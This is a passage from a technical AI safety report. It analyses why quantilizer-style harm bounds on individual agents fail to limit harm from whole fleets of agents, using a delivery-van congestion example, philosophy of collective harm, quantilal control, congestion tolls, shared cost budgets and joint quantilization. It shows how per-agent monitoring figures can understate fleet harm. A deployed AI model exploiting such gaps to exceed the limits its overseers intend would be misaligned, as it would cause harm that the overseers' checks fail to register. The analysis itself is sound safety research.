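Suppose the delivery firm has somehow learned how much harm results from any given number of vans using the shortcut. It could then replace the single cost c(a) with a population-indexed cost function, which has a separate cost function for each number n of agents that take the action. This seems like a simple fix, since the cost now depends on how many agents act alike.

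The firm has learned about total harm, but the quantilizer theorem requires a cost for one agent's action. If H(n) is the total harm when n agents take the action, the firm has to decide how much of H(n) to assign to each of the n actions.

Take a harm of 1,000 that occurs once at least 10 of 100 agents act, and that further agents do not increase. There are three obvious ways to assign it:

- The marginal cost of an action is the harm that would have been avoided if that one agent had held back and the others had not, or H(n) − H(n − 1).
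- The equal share is H(n)/n.
- The everyone-acts cost is H(100), the harm if all hundred agents took the action.

| Agents that act | Total harm | Marginal cost of each action | Equal share | Everyone-acts cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 0 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 1,000 |

When 50 agents act, the cost of each action is 0, 20 or 1,000, depending on the method used to calculate it. Only the equal shares add up to the harm that occurred. The marginal costs add up to 0 when 50 agents act and to 10,000 when 10 act.

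### The philosophers' dispute

Moral philosophers have argued about the same choice for decades because it arises in pollution, voting and overfishing. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argued against equal shares with an example in which a hundred miners are trapped by rising water. Four rescuers can save them all by standing on a platform to raise the lift. Five rescuers are available, and one of them could instead save ten other people elsewhere. If all five go to the platform, each one's share is 20 lives, which is more than ten. Under equal shares, the fifth rescuer should therefore go to the platform, even though four are enough to save the miners and the ten people elsewhere will die without him.

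Parfit's alternative is to compare what happens with and without the act, which implies that the fifth rescuer adds nothing at the platform and should go elsewhere. If only four rescuers exist, all hundred miners die unless each of them helps, and Parfit accepts that each then saves a hundred lives with the help of the others. Those contributions add up to 400 lives, four times the number of miners. This overcounting doesn't matter when the figure guides one person's choice, but it does matter when limiting a whole population's harm, because that requires adding the figures.

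The with-and-without test also gives an awkward result when each of two actions is enough to cause the harm. Two men shoot a victim at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Removing one man's shot would not have saved the victim, so by this test neither man did any harm. Each of the 50 agents in the table could offer the same excuse.

In 1984 Parfit answered that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. He defined the group responsible as the smallest one whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. This works for the two gunmen. But when 50 agents act and 10 are enough to cause the harm, any 41 of them could prevent it by holding back, so about 2.5 billion groups fit the definition. Parfit saw the same problem in a case where five people stand on a platform that needs only four.

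In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky raises a related objection by asking why someone whose act makes no difference counts as a member of the group that does the harm. Anyone who has to choose n for a fleet of AI agents faces a practical version of this question. If 50 vans use the street and 25 of them belong to the firm, the equal share is 20 when the firm counts every van and 40 when it counts only its own.

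Parfit later withdrew the appeal to sets of acts in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), and argued that the effects of single acts are always enough. He now held that, judged with all the facts known, the two gunmen acted wrongly together although neither did individually. Whether each gunman deserves blame depends on what he had reason to believe when he fired. Parfit also observed that an act's marginal effect equals the average effect when the effects are purely additive, and that the two may differ when they are not. Additive harm is also the case in which the per-action bound extends to a population.

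### The chance of being the one that tips the balance

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, defends consequentialism, the view that only results make acts right or wrong, against the charge that it excuses everyone in such cases. He rejects both equal shares and the test "what if everyone did that?" because neither measures what a particular act changes. He argues that people rarely know whether their act will be the one that matters, so they should count the chance that it will be.

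His main example is a butcher who orders 25 more chickens whenever 25 have sold. A customer might seem to have a 1 in 25 chance of making the 25th purchase and so triggering the order. For the 50 vans, the same reasoning gives each van a 1 in 50 chance of having been the tenth and an expected cost of 20, the same as its equal share.

Kagan points out that this is only a first approximation. If 67 customers buy a chicken, even the 50th purchase makes no difference, because without it the next customer would have triggered the order instead. A purchase makes a difference only if the final total is an exact multiple of 25. A customer with no special information should assume a 1 in 25 chance of affecting 25 chickens, so the expected harm is still one chicken's suffering.

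In the running example, an agent's action makes a difference only if exactly nine of the other 99 agents act. Its expected marginal cost is therefore

1,000 × P(exactly 9 of the other 99 act).

The expected marginal cost of using the shortcut is about 0.0007 when the others are human drivers and about 132 when they are quantilizers. That is about 188,000 times higher, although the van, the street and the threshold are the same in both cases. The expected marginal cost of an act therefore depends on who the other agents are as well as on the act itself.

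A driver who knew nothing about the others might treat every number from 0 to 99 as equally likely. The chance of exactly nine would then be 1 in 100, and the expected marginal cost would be 10. That estimate is about 14,000 times too high among human drivers and 13 times too low among quantilizers.

Kagan accepts that information can change the answer. He says that if a reliable source tells a customer that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken, the expected harm of one more purchase is zero. In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) argues that people usually do have relevant information. He imagines that Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If sales ever exceed 18,000, Richard will print 25,000 the next month. A customer who knows this can be almost sure that buying a shirt will not affect production. Dividing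 the extra 5,000 shirts by the number of buyers needed would wrongly suggest that each purchase leads to about one more shirt.

Budolfson argues that the chance of making a difference depends mainly on how far the expected number of actors is from the threshold. The delivery example supports this. Human drivers put an average of one van on the shortcut, nine below the threshold, so each trip is nearly harmless. Quantilizers put an average of ten vans there, exactly at the threshold.

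Budolfson stresses cases in which the expected effect of one act is far below the average effect of all such acts, but the expected effect can also be above the average. The next table, calculated for this report, compares the two for three probabilities of acting. The average effect is the expected total harm divided by the expected number of actions. It also equals one action's expected share of the harm when the harm is divided equally among all the actions.

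| Probability that each of 100 agents acts | Expected total harm | Expected marginal cost of one action | Average effect of one action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000076 | 0.0007 | 0.000076 |
| 0.1 | 549 | 132 | 54.9 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 20 |

At the first two probabilities, one more actor adds more harm than the average actor does. At 0.5, the number of actors is so far above the threshold that one more or one fewer would almost certainly change nothing.

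In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Hedden defends Kagan's approach for realistic cases. He argues that slack in a supply chain spaces thresholds farther apart but doesn't remove them, and that a rarer effect can be correspondingly larger. Richard's customer can ignore the danger only because he knows both where the threshold lies and how many others will buy, and most shoppers know neither. Hedden says that as people learn more about both, the expected effect of their act usually shrinks, except in the rare case where they turn out to be right at the threshold.

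This is a reasonable defence of Kagan's advice to shoppers, but a firm that runs a hundred quantilizers is in a different position. It knows roughly how often its agents will take each action, so it can estimate how many are likely to act together. If it also learns the threshold and finds that this number is far above it, the expected marginal cost of each action falls to almost zero. That shouldn't reassure the firm, because its agents together still cause the harm.

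Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, raises a different problem for expected marginal cost. Ms. Lavish drives a large car for fun most Sundays, while Ms. Green lives frugally and drives to the woods once in a while. If one trip by each woman releases the same emissions, the two trips have the same expected harm. If the women also enjoy their trips equally, then under this method either both trips are wrong or neither is, although most people would judge the two women differently. The per-action bound avoids part of this problem because it multiplies the cost of an act by how often an agent does it.

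### Harm without a clear threshold

Some harms seem to have no threshold. Kagan describes a torture machine with a thousand switches, each controlled by a different person. No single switch makes a difference the victim can feel, but all thousand together cause agony. He argues that this description contradicts itself. If the victim reports no pain with every switch off and great pain with every switch on, his report must change at some point, so at least one switch makes a perceptible difference. Gunnemyr (2024) writes in *Making a vague difference* that Nefsky has shown serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument without showing that his conclusion is false.

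Writing the number of agents into the cost function means assuming Kagan's view that at least one agent's act must make things worse. If H(0) is zero and H(1,000) is large, at least one of the thousand steps between them must be greater than zero, because the steps add up to the difference. Hedden argues that two outcomes can be on a par, meaning that neither is better but they aren't exactly equal. If so, a series of outcomes could get worse from beginning to end without any step making things worse, and numbers cannot represent such a series. This is probably a minor worry for jams, crashes and overloads, where engineers can count minutes or losses, but it would be more serious for harms such as a gradual loss of trust.

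### Marginal cost in the per-action bound

Even if we accept that H(n) is a number, we still have to test each way of assigning it. Marginal cost meets the theorem's formal requirements. It is never negative here, because an extra agent never reduces the harm, and it is an ordinary cost function once the other agents' behaviour is fixed. A quantilizer's expected marginal cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of a human in the same crowd.

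A low marginal cost doesn't mean a low total cost. Suppose human drivers use the shortcut with probability 0.05 instead of 0.01, and 0.1-quantilizers use it with probability 0.5. The human drivers reach ten vans on about 2.8% of days, and the quantilizers reach ten almost every day. Yet the expected marginal cost of a trip falls from about 33 among human drivers to 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ among quantilizers. Someone who monitored only this figure would record a huge improvement, even though the road was now jammed almost every day.

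It can also mislead in a trial. In the original example, a firm that tests one quantilizer among 99 human drivers would find an expected marginal cost of 0.1 × 0.0007, or 0.00007. If the firm multiplied this by a hundred, it would estimate an expected harm of 0.007 for a full fleet. The true figure is 549, about 78,000 times as much.

The problem can remain whether or not each agent knows how many others will act. Hedden gives an example in which infinitely many people each have a switch, and everyone goes to hell if infinitely many of them flip theirs. No single flip can turn a finite number of flips into an infinite one, so each person's expected marginal cost is zero whatever he believes about the others.

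In a finite population, marginal costs add up to the right total if each is measured at a different load. Budolfson quotes an argument of this kind by the philosopher Allan Gibbard about people who cheat on gas rationing. The total effect of n cheats is the effect of one cheat when nobody else cheats, plus the effect of another when one person already does, and so on. For the vans, the marginal costs are nine zeros, then 1,000, then zeros for the rest. But the proof of the per-action bound uses the same crowd for every agent, and in a crowd of 50 each agent's marginal cost is zero.

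### Equal shares in the per-action bound

Equal shares add up to the total harm, H(n), at any load, so all the agents' expected shares add up to the population's expected harm. This makes them the best of the three measures for reporting what a fleet has done, although Parfit objects to using them to decide what one person should do.

They fail in the bound because one agent's share depends on how many others act. These are the expected shares per agent, including the days on which the agent doesn't use the shortcut:

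| Agent | Among 99 humans | Among 99 quantilizers |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.00000076 | 0.549 |
| Quantilizer | 0.0000076 | 5.49 |

The bound holds within each crowd, but its reference point changes from one crowd to another, as it did with congestion. Replacing a hundred humans with a hundred quantilizers multiplies the share by about 7 million.

An equal share of the harm, H(n)/n, stays constant as n changes only if H(n) is proportional to n. In that case the harm is additive, and the cost function doesn't need to be indexed by n.

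Equal shares could also mislead designers who tried to reduce them. Once ten vans have jammed the street, each additional van lowers every van's share, although the residents suffer the same jam. The share is 100 each for ten vans and 10 each for a hundred, so a cap of 50 per van would forbid the fleet of ten but allow the fleet of a hundred.

### What if every agent did the same?

The everyone-acts cost avoids the problem of a changing crowd because H(100) is fixed for each action, so it fits the theorem as Taylor stated it. Human drivers take the shortcut with probability 0.01, so their expected cost by this measure is 10. The quantilizers' expected cost is 0.1 × 1,000, or 100, which is exactly the most the bound allows.

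But a hundred independent quantilizers cause an expected harm of about 549. Although the measure is based on the largest possible crowd, it gives too low a figure because it underestimates how often harm occurs. It treats the agents as if they shared one random draw and so did harm on only one day in ten, whereas independent agents reach the threshold on more than half of days.

The bound of 100 is correct when all the agents share one draw, but it fails for ten groups of ten agents with one draw per group, because their expected harm is about 651.

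Even for agents that share a single draw, the guarantee of "ten times the human cost" compares them with a human population that nobody has ever observed. The human figure of 10 assumes that a hundred drivers all use the shortcut on the same day, one day in a hundred. Real drivers choose separately, and their expected harm is only 0.000076.

The firm could instead count the full 1,000 against each of its hundred agents and add up the amounts. This would limit the fleet's expected harm to 100 × 100, or 10,000. The limit is valid for independent agents, but it is useless here because the harm can never exceed 1,000.

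### Harmless acts that would be harmful if everyone did them

The everyone-acts cost has another defect, on the human side of the bound. Parfit notes a familiar difficulty with asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Nobody could sensibly want everyone to practise medicine, but it doesn't follow that people should not become doctors. A society can rely on an activity because only some people do it.

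Suppose the drivers also choose where to refuel. There are 20 filling stations, and each driver picks each of them with probability 0.05. A station can handle 15 vans a day, and if more arrive, the harm at that station is 1,000. With a hundred independent human drivers, the expected harm from overcrowded stations is about 0.74 a day. But the everyone-acts cost of choosing any station is 1,000, because a hundred vans would exceed its capacity. The base distribution's expected cost is therefore 1,000, and the bound for 0.1-quantilizers is 10,000.

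These demonstrations have the small hidden loss that Carey's condition requires, but the measure makes them look disastrous. It also assigns the same cost to every station, so it can't distinguish a good choice from a bad one.

The everyone-acts cost is also not always a worst case. If the two cheapest stations make up the top tenth when ranked by price, the quantilizers split between them, with about 50 vans going to each. Both stations are then overcrowded, and the harm is 2,000, twice what it would be if all hundred vans went to one.

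The measure can even be zero for an action that contributes to serious harm. Suppose the shortcut is so narrow that two vans cannot pass each other. There is no problem if every van drives north or if every van drives south, so the everyone-acts cost of driving in either direction is zero, and the bound for the fleet is also zero. But the street jams when some vans go each way. In his 1988 draft, Parfit discusses choices of this form, where a mismatch is worse than either matching pair, and warns against ignoring what other people will actually do.

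### What indexing does achieve

A population-indexed cost function does let us write down the right quantity. If X is the number of agents that take the action, the expected harm of the population is

E[H(X)] = Σ P(X = n)·H(n),

where the sum runs over every possible load. In the running example, this formula gives 0.000076 for human drivers and 549 for quantilizers. It also works for agents whose choices are correlated, as long as P(X = n) takes the correlation into account. Nobody has to divide the harm among the agents.

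Expected harm depends on the whole distribution of loads, not just the average. A fleet of quantilizers puts ten vans on the shortcut on average. If the threshold were 11, the harm at that average load would be zero, but the fleet would reach 11 vans with probability 0.417 and cause an expected harm of about 417.

However, the formula doesn't supply the values of H(n). Human drivers so rarely crowd the street that their records would look the same whether it jammed at ten vans or could hold a hundred. When actions affect each other, as they do for vans driving in opposite directions, the firm also needs to know the harm for each combination of loads. A hundred vans can be split among four routes in 176,851 ways, but the original cost function had only four values.

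The formula doesn't restore the proof of the per-action bound either, because P(X = n) is still not linear in the agents' shared probability. Writing n next to the cost only makes this failure visible.

Unlike the original theorem, the formula requires the designers to identify the harm in advance. They also have to decide which agents to count and to estimate what happens at loads that may never have occurred. Designers who could do this would need a quantilizer much less, because they could write the harm into the stated utility function.

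## Does it help to let the cost depend on the current state?

Designers can leave the harm unknown and let it depend on the state of the world, instead of specifying it for every number of agents. A state-dependent cost function takes the state as a second input, so it can assign one cost to using the shortcut when it is empty and another when ten vans are on it.

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has extended quantilization to such problems and calls the result quantilal control. It applies to a finite Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made one after another. At each step the world is in one of a finite number of states, and the agent picks an action. The state and action determine the probability of each next state. Each state s has a known reward, R(s).

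### Limiting visits instead of actions

Quantilal control replaces the unknown cost of an action with an unknown penalty c(s) ≥ 0 for being in state s. It also replaces the base distribution with a base policy σ, which describes how a trusted human would act in each state.

The next step is to measure how often a policy π visits each state. Later steps count for less, by a factor β between 0 and 1 for each step:

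Z_π(s) = (1 − β) · Σ βⁿ · P(the state at step n is s).

These visit frequencies add up to 1. Let D be the largest value of Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s) over all states, so no state is visited more than D times as often as under the base policy. Then

Σ Z_π(s)·c(s) ≤ D · Σ Z_σ(s)·c(s).

This is the per-action bound with states in place of actions and D in place of 1/q. An adversary trying to do the most damage would put the whole penalty on the state with the highest ratio.

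The designers don't choose D directly. They state an upper limit, η, on the expected penalty of the base policy, and the method then maximises

Σ Z_π(s)·R(s) − η·D.

If η is correct, the policy's expected reward minus its expected penalty is at least this value. Visiting rare states more often is worthwhile only if it raises reward by more than η for each unit it adds to D.

The four delivery routes show how this works if we treat each route as a state and each trip as a single choice. The figures, calculated here, are in minutes:

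| Limit on the human hidden cost, η | Best ratio, D | Time saved | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 100 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 9.2 | 8.2 |
| 0.2 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5.41 | 4.91 |

With the original hidden cost of 0.05, the best policy is a 0.05-quantilizer, which guarantees a result of 8.2, compared with 7.6 for q = 0.1. With a hidden cost of 0.5, the best policy is for the firm to copy its drivers.

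The guarantee assumes that the total penalty is a sum over time, with each term depending only on the state at that moment. It covers harm from a sequence of actions only if the state records the sequence. In Taylor's example of the million trades, the state would have to include the file of trades so far. A policy with D = 2 could then reach the hostile program at most twice as often as random trading does. But the model would need a separate state for every possible file.

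### Computing the policy

The best policy needs only the current state, not the history, although it may have to choose actions at random. Kosoy's *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (2018) shows that a computer can find this policy exactly in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

The method is a linear program, which maximises a quantity subject to constraints that are all linear. Its unknowns are φ(s, a), the share of time the agent spends in state s taking action a, and V, the guaranteed result. It maximises V under these conditions:

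- The shares are non-negative and add up to 1.
- The time spent in each state matches the time that the starting point and the agent's moves bring to it.
- States that the base policy never visits get no time at all.
- For every other state s, V is at most the expected reward minus η·Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s).

Dividing φ(s, a) by the total time spent in s gives the policy's probability of taking action a there. If that total is zero, the probabilities in s can be set arbitrarily, because a lone agent following the policy never enters s.

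### When other agents create the crowd

If the state includes the number of vans on the shortcut, each agent can treat that number as a condition outside its control. The guarantee then holds however steep the unknown penalty is at high loads, provided the base policy has visited those loads often enough.

Human drivers almost never have ten vans on the shortcut at once, so if the firm estimates Z_σ from its records, the crowded states will almost certainly have a frequency of zero. Any policy that visits those states then has an infinite ratio, so no finite D limits the harm.

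Kosoy's program would keep the agent out of those states. That works if the agent controls the load, but here the other vans largely determine it. If 99 quantilizers crowd the street on most mornings, the agent will be in a crowded state whatever it does, and the program has no solution. In the original setting a solution always exists, because copying the base policy gives a ratio of 1. That guarantee fails here because the firm measured the base policy's visits under conditions that have since changed.

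The firm could instead calculate how often a human acting among 99 quantilizers would visit each state. That makes the ratios finite again, but η must then limit the human's expected penalty among those quantilizers, and nobody has measured that penalty.

Even if humans have visited the crowded states, limiting each agent separately may not limit the population. Replacing one of the hundred human drivers with a 0.1-quantilizer raises the probability of five or more vans from 0.0034 to 0.0047, an increase of 38%, so an agent that considered its own effect would conclude that it was well within a tenfold limit. But replacing all hundred drivers multiplies the probability by 284.

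### Can agents inherit human restraint?

Knowing the load helps if people already respond to it. The firm can then condition the base distribution on the load, so that what people do on empty streets is kept separate from what they do on crowded ones. A quantilizer that samples from this distribution is at most 1/q times as likely as a human at the same load to take any given action.

Suppose the vans set out one at a time, stay on the street all morning, and can see how many others are there. Human drivers take the shortcut with probability 0.01 if it has fewer than five vans and 0.0001 if it has five or more. (These numbers are invented.) 0.1-quantilizers take it with probability 0.1 in the first case and 0.001 in the second.

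A hundred quantilizers still reach five vans on nearly 98% of days. To reach ten, at least five of the remaining 95 must enter the crowded street, which happens with probability less than

C(95, 5) × 0.001⁵ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁸,

where C(95, 5) is the number of ways to choose five vans from 95. Without the restraint, the probability of reaching ten was 0.549. So the inherited restraint almost eliminates the danger if the street jams at ten vans, but it does nothing if the street jams at five.

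It is hard to learn how drivers behave when the shortcut is crowded, because it rarely is. A hundred drivers make 36,500 choices a year, but by the same model, only about 22 of those occur when five or more vans are already on the shortcut. Even if drivers ignored the crowd, there would be an 80% chance that none of the 22 choices was to take the shortcut. The firm would need to see no vans enter in about 300 such choices, or 13 years of records, to have reasonable evidence that drivers hold back.

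A base distribution learned from fewer examples might reuse the probability for an empty street, which would bring back the original problem. The firm could collect better data by deliberately crowding the street and watching how drivers respond. But drivers might learn restraint during the trial, as people in the Tokyo team's traffic game seem to have done, rather than already have it.

### Charging each agent for the delay it causes

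If the harm is known and measurable, designers can charge each agent for the cost it imposes on others at the current load. Economists have long proposed road tolls of this kind.

Suppose a bypass always takes 20 minutes, and a road through town takes 20x minutes when a share x of all drivers use it. The town road is never slower than the bypass, so selfish drivers all take it and the trip takes 20 minutes. If half of them used the bypass instead, the town road would take 10 minutes and the average trip would take 15. Selfish choices therefore make the average trip 33% longer. Brown and Marden, in *The Robustness of Marginal-Cost Taxes in Affine Congestion Games*, give this as the largest excess possible when delays rise in a straight line with traffic.

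A marginal-cost toll equals the traffic on a road multiplied by the rate at which extra traffic slows it. Here the toll is worth 20x minutes. A driver now compares 20x minutes of travel through town plus the 20x toll with the bypass's 20 minutes, so traffic settles at x = ½ without anyone assigning drivers to roads. The drivers in town save ten minutes but pay a toll worth ten minutes, so nobody gains by switching.

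The toll works perfectly only if all drivers weigh money against time in the same known way. Brown and Marden prove a formula for parallel roads that limits the loss when drivers differ. If some drivers are up to ten times as sensitive to the toll as others, total travel time is at most 9% above the minimum, as long as the toll is scaled correctly and every road carried some traffic before the toll.

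Designers of AI agents can avoid this problem within one fleet by including the charge in the stated utility. On the residential shortcut, each user's delay in minutes equals the number of users, so a van that joins Z others adds Z minutes to their total delay. If we subtract this charge, the shortcut's utility is 10 − Z.

Once four vans are on the shortcut, its utility is 6, below the ring road's 7 and the back roads' 9. Humans take those two routes with total probability 0.14, so the two routes fill the top tenth and the shortcut falls below the cutoff. If the vans set out one at a time and each sees the current load, the shortcut never has more than four vans on it. The cap on probabilities still protects against harms that the charge leaves out, but only as much as the per-action bound allows.

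Computers that share an internet link reach a similar result without a price. A typical sender raises its rate by small fixed steps and halves it when some of its data go missing, which usually means a link is overloaded. Suppose two senders use 80 and 20 units of a link with a capacity of 100. They both halve their rates, to 40 and 10, and then add 25 each to reach 65 and 35. Another round gives 57.5 and 42.5. The shares approach equality even though neither sender knows how many others there are. But the rule protects the link only if most senders follow it.

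### What happens when the information is old?

Tolls and load reports can fail if they are based on past traffic. Suppose the toll and reported travel time on the town road depend on yesterday's traffic. If everyone used the road yesterday, the toll and travel time appear to total 40 minutes today, so everyone takes the bypass. Tomorrow the total will appear to be zero, and everyone will return to the town road. The trip takes 20 minutes every day, so the toll achieves nothing.

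The same happens to the quantilizers if their charge depends on yesterday's load. After an empty day, each takes the shortcut with probability 0.1, so about ten vans use it. After a busy day, none do. If the street jams at ten vans, it will jam on about 27% of days, half as often as with no charge. Up-to-date information would limit the street to four vans, so it would never jam.

*Signalling and obfuscation for congestion control* (Mareček, Shorten and Yu, 2014) calls this back-and-forth movement "flapping". The agents in the Tokyo traffic experiment did much the same.

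Mareček and his co-authors reduce flapping by adding noise to the costs reported to agents. A central operator tells each agent what two options cost at the previous step, with separate random noise in each report. The reports are correct on average, but the differences between them spread out the agents' choices. In simulations with 40 agents, flapping continued when there was too little noise, but a well-chosen amount brought the split close to the best one, with 20% of agents on one option.

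Another tested approach is to send everyone the same range of possible costs. This can spread out agents that differ in their attitude to risk, but identical agents would all make the same choice. The operator also can't choose the right amount of noise without knowing how the agents respond.

Slower reactions can work too. If only a tenth of drivers in the toll example reconsider their route each day, the share x on the town road soon stays between 0.45 and 0.55. The average trip takes 15 + 20·(x − ½)² minutes, so within that range it is at most 0.05 minutes longer than the best possible. But slow reactions work poorly against sudden danger, because the drivers take about a week to go from an empty town road to an even split.

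### Falling back when a budget runs low

The current state can also include a running total of the harm done so far. An agent can then pursue its goal until that total nears a limit, and return to a trusted policy before exceeding it.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee for an algorithm of this kind, called SOOPER. Before each action, the algorithm adds the cost incurred so far to a deliberately high estimate of the further cost if the agent took the action and then followed the trusted policy for the rest of the episode. If the sum is below the budget, the agent may take the action. Otherwise, it follows the trusted policy until the episode ends.

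For example, suppose the budget is 10, the agent has spent 5, and the trusted policy would cost another 4. The agent can take an action that costs 0.5, since the total would be 9.5. It can't take a second one, because the total would then reach 10.

The theorem states that, with high probability, the expected total cost, with later costs counting for less, stays within the budget in every episode, even while the agent is still learning. The proof assumes, among other things, that the world's dynamics and costs change smoothly with the state and action, that the agent's model gives reliable ranges for what might happen next, and that the trusted policy is itself within the budget.

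Above all, the algorithm has to observe costs as they occur. In the theorem, the agent is uncertain how the world will respond to its actions, but it can add up the cost of each step. In Wendl and colleagues' experiments, the system also learned the cost function from data. It stayed within its limits on five simulated tasks, and on a real remote-controlled car it roughly doubled the trusted policy's reward while avoiding obstacles well enough to satisfy the constraint. Engineers can define and measure these costs, unlike the hidden costs for which Taylor designed quantilizers.

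The theorem concerns a single agent, but a calculation here shows how a shared budget could help the delivery firm. A hundred human drivers have an expected congestion cost of 1.99 a day, and the firm allows ten times that, or 597 over 30 days. A day with quantilizers costs 109. The firm can therefore run quantilizers for five days and perfect imitators of its drivers for the other 25:

5 × 109 + 25 × 1.99 ≈ 595.

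This restores the tenfold limit for the whole fleet, but the vans save less time. Over the month they save an average of 5.86 minutes a trip, compared with 8.1 for quantilizers used every day and 5.41 for human drivers.

The count can also correct a bad forecast without the firm having to work out why it was wrong. Suppose the firm trusts the per-action bound, expects a day with quantilizers to cost only 19.9, and so plans to use them all month. If daily costs instead match their true average, the total will be 545 after five days. A sixth day at the expected 19.9 and 24 days of imitation would bring the total to about 613, so the rule makes the fleet fall back to imitation in time.

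### When many agents draw on one budget

The calculation above uses one counter for the whole fleet. If each of the hundred vans had a separate budget of 597, the fleet could reach a total of 59,700 while every van stayed within its limit.

Agents that track a shared total can still exceed the budget if they act at the same time. Suppose 10 units remain in the budget, each of 100 vans wants to take an action that costs 1, and the trusted policy costs nothing. Every van sees that the budget covers its action and acts, so the total cost is 100. Giving each van a tenth of a unit prevents this, but then no van can take the action, even though the budget would cover ten of them. A shared ledger that approves requests one at a time would allow exactly ten, but it partly replaces separate agents with one controller.

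The fleet must also reserve enough for every van to fall back on the trusted policy. Suppose that policy would add a cost of 0.04 per van. If a van reserves only its own 0.04, it leaves out the 3.96 that the other 99 will add after the switch. If the harm depends on load, even a correct sum of all hundred estimates may be too low, because they may assume a human crowd that no longer exists.

A crowd can also form when all the agents fall back on the trusted policy at once. If that policy is "take the usual route", all hundred vans will take it on the same morning, whereas only 85 did with human drivers. The funds of August 2007 had a similar problem. A trusted policy for a fleet therefore has to be safe when every agent uses it at once.

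Wendl and colleagues assume that the world follows the same rules in every episode, apart from random noise, so old data remain useful. But if 99 other agents are also learning, the traffic one van meets will change as their behavior changes, and a model that was accurate last week may be wrong today.

A budget gives the least warning when harm begins at a threshold. If the street jams at ten vans, the counter records nothing until the tenth arrives. The algorithm can stop in time only if its estimate already includes the jam, and that requires both the threshold and the number of other vans about to enter. If nobody measures a harm, the counter never records it, so the agents would go on causing it while their whole budget appeared unspent.

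## Can the whole population be limited as if it were one agent?

Unlike a budget, the quantilizer theorem covers harm nobody measures. An "action" in the theorem can also be any size, so designers could treat everything the hundred vans do in a day as one action.

Joint quantilization ranks complete lists of a hundred choices, one for each van, by the vans' total stated utility. It then picks one list at random from the top fraction q of what a hundred humans would do, and each van carries out its own entry. Taylor's two-game example applied the same idea to two choices by one agent.

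Let Γ be the joint base distribution, which gives the probability of each list when N humans choose, and let Q_N be the joint quantilizer's distribution. The definition again implies a cap:

Q_N(a₁, …, a_N) ≤ Γ(a₁, …, a_N)/q.

The proof of the per-action bound then gives

expected harm from the fleet ≤ (1/q) · expected harm from N humans.

The harm can be any non-negative function of the whole list, so thresholds and congestion need no special treatment. With q = 0.1 and human drivers who choose independently, the running example becomes:

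| Harm | 100 humans | 100 separate quantilizers | Joint quantilizer, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total congestion cost | 1.99 | 109 | 19.9 |
| Probability of ten or more vans | 0.000000076 | 0.549 | 0.00000076 |
| Probability of all hundred vans | 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 10⁻¹⁹⁹ |

A firm that multiplied the human drivers' losses by ten would now have a correct upper limit. In financial mathematics, *Robust mean field control* (2026) takes a similar step. It warns that adding up a separate risk measure for each agent may miss systemic risk, and builds a measure for the whole system instead.

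### What the guarantee costs

Joint quantilization loses most of the extra time that separate quantilizers save over human drivers. By a calculation made for this report, it saves about 5.6 minutes a trip at q = 0.1, compared with 8.1 for separate quantilizers and 5.41 for human drivers. On average, fewer than two vans take the shortcut, instead of ten.

This loss of utility depends on the size of the fleet. Suppose each agent's utility under the base distribution is an independent standard normal variable (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The top tenth of that curve averages 1.755, so a hundred separate quantilizers gain a total of 175.5 over the human drivers. The total utility of a hundred humans has a standard deviation of only √100, or 10, so the top tenth of whole lists averages 17.55 in total, or 0.1755 per agent.

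The firm could also keep the agents separate and divide the allowance equally among them. Independent agents' factors multiply, so the hundred values of q must multiply to 0.1. Each agent therefore gets q = 0.1^(1/100), or about 0.977. It discards only the worst 2.3% of human behaviour and gains about 0.055, for a total of about 5.5 across all the agents.

| Agents | Separate, q = 0.1 each | Joint, q = 0.1 | Allowance divided equally |
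|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.755 | 1.755 | 1.755 |
| 100 | 175.5 | 17.55 | 5.5 |
| 10,000 | 17,550 | 175.5 | 8.6 |

The joint gain grows with the square root of the population because good and bad choices mostly cancel out when there are many agents. Some drivers are lucky on a given morning and others are unlucky, so the average hardly changes from one list to another, and picking a list from the top tenth improves the average only slightly.

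The converse of Taylor's theorem shows that no other policy with the same guarantee can gain more. The guarantee also keeps the agents close to imitators on average. Any policy that meets the joint cap, however it was designed, has a total KL divergence from the base of at most log(1/q), which is about 2.3 when q = 0.1. If the humans choose independently, the agents' individual divergences add up to no more than that total, so a hundred agents average at most 0.023 each. Pinsker's inequality then limits the average change in the probability of any given action to about 0.107 for a hundred agents and about 0.011 for 10,000.

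Would a limit on KL divergence be cheaper? Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that a policy's average reward can exceed that of its reference policy by at most

√(2 · σ² · KL),

provided that extreme rewards under the reference policy are no more common than for a normal variable with variance σ². For the fleet, σ² is 100 and the KL limit is 2.3, so no policy can gain more than about 21.5. Mroueh adds that a better alignment algorithm cannot raise this limit, although a reference policy that produces extreme rewards more often can.

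Unlike the cap, a KL limit can be divided among agents without reducing the total shift they can achieve. If each agent gets 0.023, it can shift its whole bell curve up by 0.215, and a hundred agents reach the full 21.5 with no coordinator. But they lose the tenfold guarantee. If the shortcut is the top 1% of the original curve, each agent's probability of using it rises from 0.01 to about 0.0174, which makes a crowd of ten vans more than 130 times as likely.

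### Choosing one list for everyone

A coordinator that can imitate a hundred humans can choose a list from the top tenth without ranking every possible list, which would be infeasible because a hundred vans with four routes each have about 10⁶⁰ of them. It first estimates the cutoff for the top tenth, then generates whole lists until one meets it, which takes ten attempts on average.

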